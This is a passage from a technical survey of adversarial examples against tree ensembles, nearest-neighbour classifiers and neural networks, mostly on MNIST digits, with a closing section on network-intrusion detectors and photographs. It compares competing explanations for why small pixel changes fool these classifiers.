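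Its experiments on MNIST fit this account. A single step along the gradient made a linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the test digits and a network built from linear pieces misclassify 89.4%. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to images near a stored centre, misclassified 55.4% and assigned low confidence to its mistakes. The paper concludes that using more non-linear models can reduce the weakness.

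Trees are about as non-linear as a classifier can be, yet they still have adversarial examples, so linearity is enough to cause them but isn't necessary. Part of the linearity argument still applies to an ensemble of stumps. Its output is a sum with one term per pixel, so an attacker can add up small effects from many pixels, as in a linear model. In a linear model, each effect is proportional to the size of the change, but a stump with a threshold half a gray level above blank paper gives its full effect when a blank pixel changes by one level.

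### Test error in high dimensions

A second explanation holds that any classifier with some remaining errors must have errors close to most inputs, simply because images have so many pixels. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved this for an artificial task. The data are points on two spheres in $n$ dimensions, one inside the other, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. If it is right on a share $p$ of the inner sphere, the average straight-line distance from a point there to the nearest error is at most about

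$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.4 apart. Cutting the error rate to a hundredth of that raises the limit only to 0.17.

In the proof, the set of errors that would stay farthest from everything else is a cap around one pole. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a cap that holds 1% of the surface has to reach almost to the equator. This argument doesn't depend on the type of classifier, so it would also apply to a random forest. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) derives related limits that hold whatever the shape of the boundary between the classes.

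Digits don't lie on a sphere, though. They vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a set of "errors" that contains 1% of MNIST images but lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary convolutional network they trained had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3. For the naturally trained ten-digit boosted model of Zhang and colleagues, with an error rate of about 2%, the exact average was 0.043. Average distances can therefore differ by a factor of 150 at error rates of one or two per cent. Robust splitting also suggests that error rate doesn't determine distance, since it made the boosted model's average minimum ℓ2 distance 16 times larger without changing its accuracy.

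Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned the question into a measurement. Take a region that contains at least a share α of the images, enlarge it by ε in every direction, and look for the region whose enlarged version contains the fewest images:

$$h(\alpha, \epsilon) = \min\{\, \mu(E_\epsilon) : \mu(E) \ge \alpha \,\}.$$

Here $\mu(E)$ is the share of images in region $E$, and $E_\epsilon$ is the enlarged region. If $h$ were close to 1 for small $\epsilon$, every imperfect classifier would be fragile. Among regions bounded by boxes, one held 1.15% of MNIST test images and only 7.24% after growing by 0.3 under $\ell_\infty$. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) used flat boundaries and found less growth, from 1.25% to 1.75%. For the natural boosted model, the same change of 0.3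 raises the error from about 2% to at least 95%.

The geometry of digits therefore doesn't force trees to be so fragile. But these measurements show only that a harmless place for the errors exists, and a classifier that errs only there might be impossible to learn. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that the calculation ignores the labels, so it can misjudge what a realistic classifier could achieve. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) does describe one researcher who suspected high-dimensional geometry after seeing robustness on MNIST fall suddenly as changes grew, but a sudden fall could have many causes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere result as a warning and considers it unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

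### The space between digits

Images of different digits lie far enough apart for a boundary to keep its distance from both. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of a different digit. The smallest distance between two training images with different labels was 0.737, or 188 grey levels. Between a test image and a training image it was 0.812.

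They then proved that such a gap is enough for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose the classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. After a change smaller than $r$, an image of a 2 is still less than $r$ from the set of 2s and more than $r$ from every other digit, so its label stays the same. For the MNIST training images, $r$ is about 94 grey levels.

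Under ℓ∞, the versions of an image within a given distance form a box, and a tree divides the space into boxes. Boxes reaching 93 levels around training images of different digits don't overlap, so a large enough tree could in principle classify every box correctly, but ordinary training doesn't optimize for this.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives the gaps under three measures for 10,000 digits. A classifier whose boundary lies midway between the closest pair would withstand changes of up to half the gap between them. The last two columns repeat the exact averages for Zhang and colleagues' ten-digit boosted models.

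| Measure | Smallest gap between classes | Half the gap | Natural boosted trees | Robust boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.014 | 0.278 |
| ℓ2 | 3.03 | 1.52 | 0.043 | 0.701 |
| ℓ1 | 19.16 | 9.58 | 0.207 | 1.72 |

The ℓ∞ gap is larger than Yang and colleagues' because a smaller set of images contains fewer close pairs. Even the closest pair is over thirty times as far apart as the average change that fools the natural model. The average change that fools the robust model is also less than half the distance between that pair.

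So a lack of space between classes can't explain why the smallest changes are only a few grey levels. But the gaps don't show that a classifier can learn to label new digits correctly. Two different 2s also tend to differ by almost the full brightness scale at some pixel, so the ℓ∞ gaps would probably be about the same if someone shuffled all the labels, and no classifier could learn to predict shuffled labels on new digits. Yang and colleagues warn that their measurements cover the images in the dataset and don't guarantee perfect results on all possible handwriting. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) also reports variants of MNIST with equal distances between classes but different accuracy under attack.

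Models that do use the space provide better evidence. After natural training, one of Yang and colleagues' convolutional networks was 99.20% accurate on unaltered images and 59.83% accurate under attack with changes of up to 0.1. Adversarial training raised its accuracy on unaltered images to 99.31% and its accuracy under attack to 97.21%. Robust splitting had a similar effect on boosted trees.

### Features that predict well and break easily

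Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that models rely on features that predict the class but that a small change can reverse. For a tree, such a feature can be the answer to a single question. In the earlier example with five 4s and five 9s, the question that natural training picks separates the digits perfectly, but a change of 3 levels reverses the answer.

A threshold at half a grey level may capture real information about handwriting. The grey values in MNIST come from shrinking the scans, so a value of 1 or 2 can mean that the edge of a stroke only just touched the pixel. It is therefore sensible to use the threshold to test whether any ink reached that spot, even though nobody could see the ink.

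Whether a classifier can give up these features without losing accuracy depends on the data. Yang and colleagues discuss an artificial dataset by Tsipras and colleagues in which it can't. One feature usually matches the class and is hard to change. Many others are only weakly correlated with the class but predict it well together. Suppose there are 100 of these weak features, each averaging +0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of all 100 has the right sign about 98% of the time. If an attacker shifts each feature by 0.4 towards the other class, the mean has the wrong sign 98% of the time, so a classifier can't gain the extra accuracy from these features without becoming vulnerable to this attack.

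Robust training lowers accuracy much less on digits, because it can often keep a split on the same pixel and move only the threshold. So for trees on MNIST, the fragile feature is usually a badly placed threshold on a useful pixel. Yang and colleagues object that the artificial data are unrealistic because noise makes the two classes overlap, whereas the classes in the image sets they measured do not.

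The results on photographs are harder to interpret because two explanations could both be true. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of the researchers' network from 93.81% to 83.51%, as would be expected if the network had given up useful features. The researchers instead blame the training methods, because the adversarially trained network was still 99.84% accurate on its training images.

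### Classifiers that compare whole images

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training images and gives a new image the label of the closest one. Like a tree, it gives a constant answer within each region and jumps at the edges. If the jumps themselves caused fragility, it should be as fragile as a tree.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, showed how to compute its minimal perturbation exactly. For each stored image of a wrong class, they look for the smallest change that brings the new image at least as close to it as to every stored image of the right class. The smallest of these results is the answer. Computing time grows only polynomially with the number of stored images, whereas no such method is known for tree ensembles. With just one stored image of each class, the minimum under ℓ2 is

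$$\frac{d_{\text{wrong}}^2 - d_{\text{right}}^2}{2D},$$

where the two $d$s are the distances from the new image to the stored ones and $D$ is the distance between the stored ones. If these are 7, 5 and 8, the change has to be at least (49 − 25)/16 = 1.5.

Wang and colleagues report that on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST a nearest-neighbour classifier can have a lower error under worst-case changes than a convolutional network. They did not include trees in the comparison, but a nearest-neighbour classifier's output also jumps between classes, so such jumps are unlikely to be what makes trees vulnerable. More likely, the difference is that a nearest-neighbour classifier uses every pixel. A change of ℓ2 size 1 alters the distance to any stored image by at most 1, so an image whose nearest wrong neighbour is 2 units farther away than its nearest right one withstands every change smaller than 1. A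 tree has no such protection, because each of its tests depends on one pixel. This explanation would also fit the good results of the RBF network and of Kantchelian and colleagues' kernel machine, which both measure similarity to whole images.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a theoretical reason to expect this robustness. Suppose the classes are 3 units apart and an attacker can move an image by 0.5. The altered image is then at least 2.5 from any other class. If every possible digit has a stored image of its own class within 2 units, the altered image is at most 2.5 from that stored image, and the answer stays right. A method that only learns to give the right answer close to each training image needs examples packed twice as tightly, which can require vastly more of them. It is unclear whether 60,000 digits cover handwriting densely enough for the argument to apply.

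In the same paper's MNIST experiments, a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy under changes of up to 0.5 per pixel, which reduced a robustly trained network to 0%. The classifier's true worst-case accuracy must be much lower, because changes of that size can turn any digit into a uniform mid-grey image. The classifier gives that image a single answer, so it can be right on only about a tenth of the digits. The attack must therefore have missed most of the adversarial examples. The images that did fool the nearest-neighbour classifier are more informative, because they began to look like the digit it mistook them for. The changes that fooled forests, described earlier, are mostly too small to make one digit look like another.

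None of the studies discussed here includes an attack on a deep forest, which stacks several layers of forests and passes each layer's class probabilities to the next. Deep forests may well share the weakness of ordinary forests, because every layer still compares numbers with thresholds, but averaging between layers could hide or reduce that weakness.

### Did readable rules help anyone foresee this?

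In these studies, nobody predicted the failures by reading the rules. Anyone who read the rules of Demontis and colleagues' forest could have spotted its threshold at 0.002, but the researchers used that threshold to explain the forest's failure after they had attacked it. Andriushchenko and Hein likewise plotted their thresholds when the weakness was already known, and Kantchelian and colleagues found the failures by solving an optimisation problem.

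Reading one tree's rules also isn't enough to predict the majority vote of hundreds, so analysts often use attribution methods such as SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features to show how much each contributed. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* measured how these attributions shift under attack in cybersecurity classifiers. Its stability score is near 1 if the attributions shift only at the largest permitted change to the input, and near 0 if the smallest change already shifts them about as far. Under the gradient-estimating attack ZOO, forests scored 0.14 to 0.29 and XGBoost 0.06 to 0.16. XGBoost scored this low even where its accuracy had hardly dropped, so attributions can shift while predictions stay correct. But the score is relative to each model's own largest shift, so it doesn't show whether the shifts were large enough to mislead an analyst.

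### Network traffic and photographs

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (November 2026), Zaro found tree ensembles that were robust without special training. Zaro trained four detectors to separate attacks from normal network traffic, using 82 measurements of each connection. The attacker could alter 42 of these, such as the size and timing of its own packets, but not the server's replies or the protocol fields. Whole-number measurements had to stay whole, and averages had to stay between the minimum and the maximum. For the tree ensembles, Zaro solved the evasion problem with the mixed-integer method of Kantchelian and colleagues. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector still caught.

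| Detector | Changes up to 0.2 | Changes up to 0.5 | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8–99.9% | 98.8–99.3% | exact search |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.3–99.7% | exact search |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 18.7% | attack |
| Transformer network | 94.6% | 66.7% | attack |

Zaro measures these changes in standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, where a change of 0.2 can nearly double a typical measurement and a change of 0.5 can multiply it by five. The exact ranges are narrow because the solver left only 49 cases undecided. The order of the models is the reverse of their order on digits.

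Zaro suspects that many of the trees' splits test measurements that the attacker can't alter, but has not checked this. The alarm rule may also matter. A forest that tells 2s from 6s takes the majority vote of its trees, whereas these detectors set their alarm threshold at the score that only 1% of normal traffic exceeds. If that threshold is low, an attack escapes detection only when nearly all the trees classify it as harmless.

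Other traffic detectors have failed badly, including Raj and colleagues' forest. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, XGBoost was 97.4% accurate on a different traffic dataset, but its accuracy under a random search attack averaged 29.9% across changes of up to 0.3 standard deviations. The attack could alter all 43 features, including the protocol and type of service, which are stored as arbitrary code numbers and have no meaningful fractional values. The datasets and scales differ too much to compare directly, but the results suggest that a tree ensemble's robustness depends heavily on which features an attacker can change and how. The usual tests on MNIST let an attacker change every pixel.

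Robustness to small changes also didn't make Zaro's detectors good at recognising new kinds of attack. When training left out a whole family of attacks, the forest caught 76.2% of that family on average, XGBoost caught 40.2%, and the two networks caught 25.8% and 22.8%.

Much less is known about forests on photographs. MNIST digits all have about the same size and position, so testing one fixed pixel is informative. In a photograph the object can be anywhere, and forests are seldom accurate on the raw pixels. Even Andriushchenko and Hein's robust boosted trees misclassified more than half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and it is hard to say what robustness means for a classifier with that error rate.

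The ranking on digits may not hold on photographs, because naturally trained networks are far more fragile on them. The accuracy of Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 93.81% to zero under changes of up to 8 grey levels. On a selection of larger photographs from ImageNet, another network's accuracy fell from 93.47% to 7.89% under changes of little more than one level. Closeness between classes explains this fragility no better than it does on MNIST. The smallest gap between classes was 0.212 (54 levels) on CIFAR-10 and, excluding a few duplicate or very noisy images, 0.180 (46 levels) on the ImageNet selection. *OCCAM* (2024) also found clear gaps between classes in Tiny ImageNet, another set of photographs.

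A forest can be more useful on photographs if another program first turns the pixels into descriptions of shape or texture. An attacker must then change the pixels so that these descriptions cross the forest's thresholds, and the outcome of the attack depends on both programs. None of the exact results for forests covers such a system.
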